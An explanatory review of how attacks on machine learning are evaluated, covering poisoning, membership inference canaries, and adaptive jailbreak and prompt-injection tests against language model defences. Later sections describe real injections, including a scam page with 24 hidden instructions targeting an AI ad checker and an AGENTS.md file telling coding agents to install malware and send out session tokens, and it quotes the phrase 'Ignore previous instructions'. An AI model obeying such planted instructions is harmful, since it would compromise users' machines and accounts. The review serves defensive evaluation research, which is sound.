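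EPA also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with only 500 training pictures each. In one comparison, gradient matching succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts on high-EPA pictures, 84 per cent on medium-EPA ones and 25 per cent on low-EPA ones, so the low-EPA pictures, which should have been the easiest to attack, were the hardest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too little data to learn the classes properly, which makes their predictions erratic during training.

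The same EPA applies whichever false label the attacker wants, though the label affects his chances. Xu and colleagues therefore add two measures that take it into account. The first, the poisoning distance δ, starts from a clean network with weights w and takes one step in the direction that makes the false label y′ more likely for the target x. It is the smallest step that changes the answer:

δ = min { η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = y′ }

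Here f gives the network's answer, and g is the gradient of its error if y′ were the correct label.

The second measure, τ, estimates how much poisoned data it would take to keep the network at the new weights, w′ = w − δg. The clean data pull the weights away from w′, and the poisoned data have to cancel that pull. The calculation is

τ = max { ⟨w′, ḡ⟩ / C, 0 }

where ḡ is the average gradient of the clean data at w′, ⟨w′, ḡ⟩ is its inner product with w′, and C depends only on the number of classes. Training cannot settle at w′ if the poisoned share of the data is below τ. Xu and colleagues call τ a lower bound on the budget, but it is a lower bound only for reaching those particular weights. Other weights might also misclassify the target and need less poison.

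The two measures, δ and τ, were tested on the false labels that were, on average, hardest and easiest to induce for each of the ten classes. Both measures ranked the two labels correctly for eight of the ten classes. The differences were small compared with the variation between pictures, so both measures are better at comparing groups than at predicting a single attack.

### Should a test use the hardest targets?

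Xu and colleagues recommend that testers report success on the few per cent of targets with the highest EPA instead of on a random sample. They argue that security concerns the worst case, and that an attack which works only on easy targets does not reflect the real threat.

The hardest target is the attacker's worst case, but the defender has to worry about the easiest one. An attacker who can choose any aeroplane and any false label can use one of the 528 combinations that succeeded on all eight networks. A combination with a true success rate of about 70 per cent could also succeed eight times out of eight, but among so many, the attacker can very probably find one that hardly ever fails. A defender who read only that poisoning succeeds in 47 per cent of attempts on hard aeroplanes would greatly underestimate this attacker.

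The error would be worse in a test of a defence. Suppose a defence lowers an attack's success rate on hard targets from 47 to 5 per cent but leaves it at 94 per cent on easy ones. A test on hard targets would make the defence look excellent, but an attacker free to choose targets could pick easy ones and still succeed 94 per cent of the time.

The recommendation makes more sense for an attacker who cannot choose his target, like the man with the bag. If his bag is a hard target, he should expect the success rate for hard targets. But he doesn't know that it is hard until he tests it, and most bags are not. The average over random targets better describes many such attackers, each with his own target. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can further raise his chances by choosing the false label.

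Hard targets are also useful for comparing two attack methods. If both methods always succeed on 60 easy targets out of 100, their success rates can differ only on the other 40, so testing only those saves a lot of training.

For defence, Xu and colleagues recommend protecting the low-EPA pictures first, for instance by having people inspect them or by checking whether several networks disagree about them. They acknowledge that an attacker could use the EPA ranking to find easy targets, but consider the added risk limited because he could already find them by running many attacks. The ranking would still save him a lot of work. On their hardware, calculating δ for all nine false labels of a picture took 1.3 seconds, while their experiments with networks trained from scratch took up to an hour and forty minutes. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender should assume that the attacker has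 the ranking too, since it requires only clean data or a clean network.

### The most exposed record

In privacy research, the worst case usually means the person who is easiest to expose. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested defences against membership inference for this worst case in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*.

They used an existing attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many models, some with the record in question and some without. He measures each model's confidence in the record's label, then fits one bell curve to the results from models that saw the record and another to the results from those that did not. He concludes that the record was in the victim's training data if the victim model's confidence is sufficiently more likely under the first curve than under the second.

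Researchers often report the share of members that such an attack identifies while wrongly naming at most 0.1 per cent of non-members. This measure is stricter than counting correct guesses, because an attacker who is right slightly more often than chance has not confidently identified anyone. Aerni and colleagues applied the attack to models that had each trained on half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. It identified 4 per cent of members, correctly naming about 1,000 pictures and wrongly naming about 25.

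That 4 per cent is an average over the members. To see how the rate varied between pictures, they used 20,000 models, each trained on a different random half of the pictures, and calculated the rate for each picture. The attack identified the most exposed picture in 99.9 per cent of the models trained on it, again with at most 0.1 per cent false accusations.

An average can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. Suppose a program outputs only whether one particular patient is in the data. That patient has no privacy, but in a dataset of 25,000 patients the program exposes only 0.004 per cent of them. Adding more patients would improve the average without protecting that patient.

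### How inserted test records work

Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence they want to test. Aerni and colleagues instead trained 64 models per defence and inserted 500 test records, known as canaries, which they designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed natural record. Each canary was in the training data of exactly 32 models, and the other 49,500 pictures were in the training data of all 64.

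Testing 64 models on 500 records each gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about records that the model had not seen. A false accusation rate of 0.1 per cent then corresponds to 16 errors, enough for a usable estimate. With a single test record, the same 64 models would give only 32 guesses about unseen records.

The usual canary was an ordinary picture with a random wrong label. A model trained on a picture of a dog labelled "truck" tends to give "truck" a high score, while a model trained without that picture classifies it as "dog". No rule predicts the random labels, so the model has to memorise each one. The most exposed natural pictures in CIFAR-10 were similar, and included people labelled "truck" and a boat on land.

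The result depends heavily on which pictures are used as canaries. Five hundred random pictures would have given about 4 per cent, the same as the whole collection. Even the 500 most exposed natural pictures gave only 63 per cent, because the risk falls quickly after the first few. The mislabelled pictures came close to the 99.9 per cent of the single most exposed picture.

### Five defences tested again

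Aerni and colleagues tested five defences, adapting the attack or the canaries where necessary. One defence, HAMP, replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones and keeps only the order of its answers. LiRA depends on those scores, and identified only 2.1 per cent of members among ordinary pictures. Aerni and colleagues then ignored the scores and checked which of 18 slightly altered copies of a picture the model labelled correctly. This nearly tripled the rate, even without canaries.

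Another defence, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns each picture's label from the answers of the models that did not train on that picture. SELENA's inventors proved that this reveals nothing about a picture's membership when someone queries only that picture, but the proof does not cover the influence of similar pictures. If the data contain a mislabelled dog and a near-copy of it, models trained on the first can give the copy the same wrong label, and the final model learns from that answer. The attack identified 14 per cent of mislabelled pictures without copies, and 53 per cent when each had a near-copy that was in the training data half the time. When Aerni and colleagues always included the copy, the attack was almost perfect.

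The third defence was a model that learns mainly from unlabelled pictures, so wrong labels reveal little about it. The canaries were therefore pictures from a different collection, and an attacker with access to the model's internals identified up to 65 per cent of them.

Across the five defences, the attack identified canaries at between 2 and more than 50 times the rate for ordinary pictures. One defence, which trains its final model only on synthetic pictures, was among the most private of the five by the population average but the second worst for canaries, 72 per cent of which the attack identified. A hospital that relied on the average could therefore have chosen this defence for the patients it protects least.

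Aerni and colleagues compared the defences with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds random noise. A lot of noise gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy but makes the model less accurate. They used so little noise that the guarantee was meaningless, but DP-SGD still did better than the other defences. Those with similar accuracy exposed at least 5.5 times as many canaries.

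These results all come from one collection of photographs, and the canaries represent unusual records. For a typical picture, the population average of 4 per cent is probably more accurate than 99.9, and may be too high, since a few very exposed pictures raise it. But people whose data are in a training set usually can't tell whether their record is unusual. A patient with a rare disease, for example, may be more exposed than average.

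### What later tests have added

Researchers have since taken up parts of this approach. *ImpMIA* (2025) criticises averages over all guesses because they can make an attack look competitive even if it identifies hardly any members at a low false positive rate. It instead reports the share of members identified at that rate. This measure corrects for unreliable guesses, but it is still an average over members, so it can hide a member whom the attacker nearly always identifies.

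*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses the same design as Aerni and colleagues, with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models. It tests undefended models, DP-SGD and RelaxLoss, another of the five defences from 2024. It calls the share of members identified at a false-accusation rate of 0.1 per cent a worst-case measure, because a few confident identifications can raise it. "Worst case" here refers to the attacker's most confident guesses. The test focuses on the most exposed records because it uses canaries.

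*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a study of language models, shows how much the result depends on the canaries. Each canary appeared only once in the training data. Canaries marked with a pattern of random noise revealed more leakage than ones containing a rare token (a word or piece of a word). A standard attack on ordinary training text found no signal, so a tester who ran only that attack might have concluded that the model leaked nothing.

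Canaries can also make each other harder to detect. If many of them were pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would stand out less. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) presents a way to design canaries that interfere less with one another in tests that train only one model. The method finds more leakage than earlier designs did, so some earlier estimates were too low.

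Optimising canaries does not always improve an attack much. *Curation Leaks* (2026) studies attacks on data curation, the selection of examples for training. For one selection method, the researchers found canaries whose presence they could reliably detect. For another, called TRAK, optimised canaries did little better than the original attack. They suspect this is because TRAK mixes each canary's signal with those of thousands of records the attacker does not control. TRAK may be harder to attack, or it may be that nobody has found the right canary for it yet.

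## Language model defences tested with fixed and with adapted attacks

When Aerni and colleagues retested privacy defences, they adapted the attack wherever the standard version did not suit the defence. Developers who protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection have often not done this. Many test a defence with a fixed attack, meaning a collection of prompts that worked on earlier models, or run someone else's search program with its usual settings.

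An attacker who knows the defence would not rely on old prompts written to fool a different system. Against a new defence, those prompts may be little better than random ones. A success rate near zero may therefore mean that the defence is strong, or only that the prompts are out of date.

### How defences of image classifiers failed

Researchers had already seen this problem with image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences against adversarial examples published at leading conferences. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting such examples.

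One common reason was that the defence disrupted the attack used in the test without removing the model's weakness. Projected gradient descent uses the gradient to decide how to change the input. If a defence rounds off the colours of a picture before classifying it, tiny changes usually don't change the answer, so the gradient gives no direction and the standard attack fails. Slightly larger changes may still cause a wrong answer, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

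Training on adversarial examples went through a similar phase. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of examples made in advance soon failed against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when developers reran the attack against the current model throughout training, and only against the kind of attack they had used.

Testers can easily adapt attacks on image models, because gradient methods are fast and far better than people at finding the right changes. Text is harder to search because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on language models as slow, computationally demanding and often worse than an expert working by hand. They think this is why testers have resorted to fixed collections of prompts and small search budgets.

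### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate detector to screen text. The remaining two rely on a secret, such as a hidden task that the model should complete unless an injection diverts it.

The tests used four methods to find attacks. The first followed gradients. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposed attacks and learned from their scores. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts so far. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The attacker had one of three levels of access: full knowledge of the model, its output scores, or its text alone. In the reinforcement learning tests, the attacking model also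 received the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence.

The developers of most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. Against MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded in 2 per cent of cases and the evolutionary search in 96 per cent.

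The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI also used. Each figure is the percentage of scenarios, out of up to 80, in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
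| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested the model with this attack could have added even a useless defence and reported that no attack succeeded.

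The table also qualifies the paper's conclusions. The search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini never exceeded 81 per cent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but did not try one. They also write that defences based on instructions add no robustness, yet Spotlighting cut the success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent. That is a large difference for 80 scenarios, although the search varies considerably from run to run. PIGuard did best with Gemini, but it reduced the share of legitimate tasks the model completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

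Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates may not be comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original evaluation, so the benchmarks differed, and they chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. For one defence, the reported figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs to support assuming that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. His conditions support the first assumption better than the second, since they allow a cipher that is undecipherable only in practice, which may simply take too long to break. Nasr and colleagues also accept, in principle, defences that would take too long to break, but they would not count a defence as secure if an attacker could break it by running a cluster of ordinary AI chips for a day.

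### The same gap in a single model

CAISI's hijacking tests show a similar gap in a model without any added defence. The model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI worked with red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks specifically against the upgraded model. These raised the success rate from 11 to 81 per cent.

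Anyone who compared the two versions of the model on the old attacks alone would have seen that the model had improved, but would have badly underestimated the remaining risk, because a real attacker had no reason to keep using those attacks.

### Why a low rate per attempt is compatible with a breach of every model

The security firm Gray Swan ran a larger public test with several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models from late 2025. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 per cent of attempts. They breached all 13 models, with success rates ranging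 from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results are compatible because a model counts as breached after a single success. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so a success rate of 0.5 per cent means about 60 succeeded. Even if each attempt had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success would have been about 70 per cent. The finding that every model was breached therefore depends on how many people tried and for how long, and a much more robust model would probably have been breached too.

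The share of scenarios breached is more informative. Participants succeeded in all 37 scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 13 with Claude Opus 4.5. A company that used Opus 4.5 for tasks like those in the other 24 scenarios might never have encountered a successful attack, although a few hundred failed attempts per scenario are not enough to show that none exists.

The success rate per attempt also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try attacks, look at the agent's responses and submit only those they thought had worked. They made 67,634 submissions, of which 12.8 per cent succeeded. Both this rate and the 3.2 per cent rate average over beginners, experiments and dead ends, so neither measures how often a skilled attacker's best attack succeeds.

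Such averages can make a defence look harmful. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when the model had no defence, and 23.8 per cent succeeded when it had PromptGuard. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The organisers rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so people who had already succeeded probably kept submitting shorter versions, perhaps more often in one challenge than in the other.

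Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But the participants did not necessarily find the best attacks, so an expert with the same information could exceed these average rates.

In the competition, the success of a fixed attack also depended heavily on which model it had first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the others. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded 0 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5. A tester who used only attacks from the weaker model would therefore have found no weakness in Opus 4.5, although people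 had hijacked it in 13 scenarios.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their targets. With a fixed benchmark, testers cannot search for new attacks or tailor them to the target, but they need far fewer resources to rerun it when a new model comes out.

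### Knowledge, effort and skill

An adapted attack may do better because the attacker knows the defence, searches for longer, or is good at choosing what to try. The rise from 11 to 81 per cent in CAISI's results combines all three effects. Other experiments come closer to varying one factor at a time.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured how much an attack gains by taking the defence into account. They attacked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, behind a filter that rejects improbable-looking text. With 100 search steps, the attack succeeded on 88 per cent of 50 harmful requests when the search covered both the model and the filter, compared with 8 per cent when it covered the model alone.

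Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with four defences on three models. The defended models refused 70 to 100 per cent of the requests when the attacker had prepared his text on an undefended model, but only 0 to 2 per cent when he had prepared it on the defended system. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so some attacks counted as successful may have produced useless answers, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

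Knowing the defence's design made less difference in Nasr and colleagues' test of MELON on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The fixed attack succeeded in 23 per cent of scenarios. The evolutionary search succeeded in 76 per cent with no information about the defence and in 95 per cent with full knowledge of the paper and its implementation.

The difference between the two experiments probably comes from feedback. Chen and colleagues' uninformed attack was not run against the filter until the final test. The search against MELON could test attempts on the defended system and build on whatever worked, so it got past the defence without prior knowledge of the mechanism. An attacker who can query a system in this way gets much of the benefit of knowing its design, which is a practical reason not to rely on keeping the design secret.

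More search effort also helped, but less. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 steps increased Chen and colleagues' success rate from 88 to 99.3 per cent. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, but their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Both attacks were already good, and more steps may not help a poorly directed search.

A badly built attack can easily make a defence look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues changed three other details of their attack program, one at a time, and the success rate at 100 steps fell from 88 per cent to between 9 and 43 per cent. One of these versions succeeded on 42, 82 and 4 per cent of the requests with three random seeds, so a tester who ran it only once could have judged the same defence nearly useless or nearly perfect.

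The clearest test of skill is *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, for which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them based on public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 from the same techniques. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 test requests in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

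| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For the two weaker models, a combination chosen by the red-teamer was 12 and 26 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak as a random one. The techniques and the test requests were the same, so the difference comes from the red-teamer's knowledge of which techniques tend to work. The red-teamer did not tailor the choices to a particular model or field, so a more specialised expert could probably do better.

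The random combinations still revealed the weak points in nearly the right order. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five fields, the average success rates of random and chosen combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. However, the random combinations were a poor guide to how easily an expert could exploit those weak points.

It is harder to tell how much skill contributed when people competed with a search program. Nasr and colleagues gave both the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. But this compares up to several hundred people with one run of the program. Only three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program. Much of the human advantage may therefore have come from many independent attempts by people with different ideas.

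### Bounds on the worst case

A successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, however skilled the attacker. To show that it is no worse, a defender needs a proof that covers every attack in some class. Chen and colleagues worked on both attacks and proofs.

Against deterministic defences, the attack by Chen and colleagues left no refusals in 11 of the 12 combinations of defence and model, and 2 per cent in the twelfth. Against defences that randomly alter the input, the models still refused 62 to 88 per cent of the requests. Chen and colleagues doubt that these defences are as strong as this suggests. They suspect that the randomness makes inputs that would work harder to find but doesn't remove them, much as may have happened with DiffPure.

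They therefore calculated guarantees for detectors that use randomness. In the simplest version, the defender hides each token of a request with probability β, and a detector judges what remains. Suppose the detector flags the original harmful request with probability p, and the attacker then replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ, all the replaced tokens are hidden, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The other cases have a total probability of 1 − βᵈ, so even if the attack succeeds in all of them, the probability p′ of flagging the altered request satisfies

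p′ ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.999, the detector still flags at least 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009, or 0.9 per cent, of the randomly masked versions if the attacker replaces two tokens. If he replaces three, the guarantee falls to zero. A guarantee this small is useful only if the system treats a request as harmful even when the detector flags very few versions. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046 per cent.

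With this method and threshold, the guarantee for a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o covered changes to 2.00 tokens on average, while the attacks in the experiments added 20. When the researchers recalculated some of the guarantees with a threshold of 10 per cent, the average fell to zero. A very low threshold also risks blocking harmless requests. The researchers chose their threshold using a set of ordinary prompts, but did not measure the false alarm rate on an independent set.

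The worst case for these randomised defences is therefore still uncertain. The best attack probably understates it, and the proof covers only very small changes. A guarantee in terms of tokens also fits language poorly, because replacing one word can make a harmful request harmless, and rewording the whole request may not change its meaning.

### What it costs to break a defence

If testers may search for as long as they like, nearly every defence will eventually fail, and the result will not distinguish a defence that takes a minute to break from one that takes a year. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise success rates reported after a fixed number of queries, because these treat all attacks as requiring equal effort. They cite Nasr and colleagues as evidence that weak tests overestimate robustness, and argue that the underlying problem is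 that tests do not fully account for the effort attacks require. They compare a model that complies with a harmful request at once with one that complies only on the tenth attempt. Both have a success rate of 100 per cent after ten attempts, although the second takes ten times the effort.

The objection to unlimited search is weaker against Nasr and colleagues' own experiments, because their attacks did not need enormous effort. In the AgentDojo scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Adding PIGuard to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the median from 13 to 46, but few attackers would give up because they needed 33 more queries.

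Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring the computation an attack needs. They find the smallest number of steps within which the attack breaks at least 50 per cent of requests, then take the average number of arithmetic operations used on each request by that step. Cryptographers call this kind of quantity a work factor.

The study compared the open model Qwen3 4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The table gives the amount of computation in trillions of operations.

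| Attack | Original model | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient search | 50% not reached | 189.0 |

The safety training made rewriting attacks take 43 per cent more effort, but made the model easier to break by gradient search. An attacker who knows these figures would use templates, which took only 16 per cent more effort. The attacker may need less effort than the test measured, because the test program picked its templates at random from a list of eight, and someone who knew which ones worked best could start with them.

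The computation an attack uses is an imperfect measure of how difficult or expensive the attack is. Breaking the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 by gradient search took 20 times as much computation as breaking the 0.5-billion-parameter version. But the larger model is 14 times the size, so each step takes roughly 14 times as much computation even if the model is no harder to fool. The entry "not reached" means only that the attack failed to reach 50 per cent within ten steps, whereas its inventors had run it for 500. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot pays the provider's prices, or nothing, while the provider does the computing.

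*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead combines success and cost in one score. A request that the attacker breaks without additional queries counts as 1, and a failure counts as 0. Later successes are discounted, and the discount grows quadratically with the number of additional queries. A single score is convenient for ranking attacks, but it hides a difference that matters to a defender, between an attack that breaks half the requests immediately and one that breaks them all slowly.

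Timm and colleagues used their own tools to search at random for universal jailbreaks, and finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They caution that these figures are useful for comparing models but are not what an attacker without their tools would pay. The cost also depends on the attacker's skill. With Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, compared with more than three in four of the red-teamer's combinations, so an expert would need to test far fewer.

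Neither the random nor the chosen combinations produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues could give only a lower bound on the cost for these models. The bound applies to an attacker who draws combinations at random from the study's collection. The researchers left out attacks that adjust to the model's answers because running them across so many requests would have been too expensive, although they consider such attacks particularly effective against the most robust models.

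## What the measured rates say about attacks in the real world

A bank that reads about an attack on spam filters wants to know what the published success rate means for its own mail. If the experimenter drew the settings at random, a common argument runs as follows:

1. With random settings, the attack succeeded at a rate r.
2. A real attacker knows the algorithm.
3. He can therefore choose better settings.
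4. So his success rate will be higher than r.

The argument nearly works for an attacker who controls everything the tester drew at random and meets the same situations as often as the tester did. His success rate will be at least r, though not always higher, as the combination lock shows. Many real attackers don't fit this description, and each step of the argument can fail.

### From the test to a real attack

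The rate r applies to the tested system, and a deployed system may differ. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran backdoor attacks, and changing how the victim trained its network was enough to make one of them nearly useless.

The second step is the easiest to defend, because methods leak and many companies start from models that outsiders may also be able to get. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and 48.1 per cent said they take a third party's model and train it further on their own data.

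However, an attacker usually needs more than the algorithm to choose better settings. In the survey, 75.5 per cent of participants said that outsiders had no access to their model, and 71.6 per cent said the same of their training data. To fool a model with altered inputs, a white-box attacker needs the model itself and a way to submit inputs. Only 4.1 per cent of participants gave outsiders both. A black-box attacker doesn't need the model itself, and 34.6 per cent of participants gave outsiders enough access for that kind of attack.

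These figures count only the access that companies give to the public. They leave out access by employees, clients and thieves. About a quarter of the participants skipped at least one of the main questions about access, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Grosse and colleagues ran the survey in 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to attacks on today's language model agents.

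An attacker without the model can still tune his attack if he gets feedback. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the version that does best against the detector. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one automated attack that adds random tokens to an injection and keeps them if a probability score rises, and another that uses only the model's text output.

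The number of queries allowed varies widely between systems. In the survey, 36.5 per cent of participants allowed outsiders no queries, 15.6 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with eleven black-box attacks. Eight of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 per cent of participants reported a limit in that range. They conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or none, which about 24 per cent of participants reported, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks.

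Some systems give the attacker almost nothing to learn from. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer has trouble finding out what stopped him.

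Layers can also make the conclusion false when the first three steps are true. Suppose random padding gets 8 per cent of spam past a filter and the best padding gets 60 per cent past it, but another layer blocks nine in ten of the spammer's messages, regardless of content, because his accounts are new. Only 6 per cent then arrive. Choosing the best padding still helped him, since random padding would have got 0.8 per cent through, but a prediction of more than 8 per cent would have been wrong.

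Attackers may also control less than the tester did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, points out that measurements of network traffic constrain one another. For instance, an attacker who sends more packets also sends more bytes. A tester who changes each measurement separately may therefore be testing traffic that nobody could send.

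Most of these obstacles make real attacks succeed less often than the argument predicts, but real attacks can also succeed more often than those in the test. Attackers can use material that was in neither the training data nor the test, as in the phishing pages described below. The argument therefore supports only a comparison between choosing settings and drawing them at random against the same system. It does not show whether either method would succeed at a rate above r in the field.

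### What real attackers knew and how they chose

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its live phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to examine by hand. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found decades-old tricks, which require a general idea of how filters work but no knowledge of this detector's parameters. They also published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

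However, the data contain only pages that the detector could not classify with high confidence. If a phisher had used gradients to build a page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence, nobody would have sent it to the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

The idea for the work came from a research seminar in 2022, where people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Their guesses draw on experience, so an average over random settings describes them less well than it would if they guessed at random. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the team in third place used 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. FAR.AI's red-teamer also guessed from experience,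 and those choices did far better than random combinations. An attacker who guesses this way does better than a random draw and probably worse than a full search.

More recent evidence comes from prompt injections that people have placed on the web. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, used the Gemini model to classify the intent, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to get a business recommended, and attempts to keep agents away. A few pages were meant to steal data, but the researchers saw no significant use of the methods that security experts had published in 2025. Others contained instructions to delete all the user's files, in a form that Google thought unlikely to work. The people who wrote these pages knew that agents read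 web pages and sometimes follow instructions in them, and most seem to have used the first wording they thought of.

This search would tend to miss the best attacks. An attacker who had tested his injection against detectors would avoid stock phrases, and the archive leaves out most social media. The security company Forcepoint did its own search at about the same time, covered in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but it too looked for patterns like "Ignore previous instructions". Both searches would therefore tend to miss the same kind of attack, so their agreement is little evidence of how sophisticated attackers are.

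Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more determined attempt in December 2025. A scam page for "military glasses" contained 24 injections meant to make an AI system that checks advertisements approve it. Apparently not knowing which technique would work, the scammer hid the injections in several ways, including zero-size letters, encoded text and different languages, and labelled the techniques in the page's code.

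A tester who measured each technique separately and reported the mean would underestimate this scammer's chance of success. If each injection had a 5 per cent chance of working, and the chances were independent, at least one of the 24 would work 71 per cent of the time. The chances are probably related, because a checker that ignores one hidden instruction is likely to ignore others. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad checker in actual use. The attacks in its wider data show little technical refinement. Social engineering, such as posing as an administrator, made up 85.2 per cent of the jailbreak methods it recorded, and about three quarters of the pages had only one injection.

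Another attacker relied entirely on coding agents' normal behavior of taking instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security firm Forever Security found a malicious file with this name in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which give access to the user's logged-in accounts. The firm stopped the attack before it did much damage and later reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

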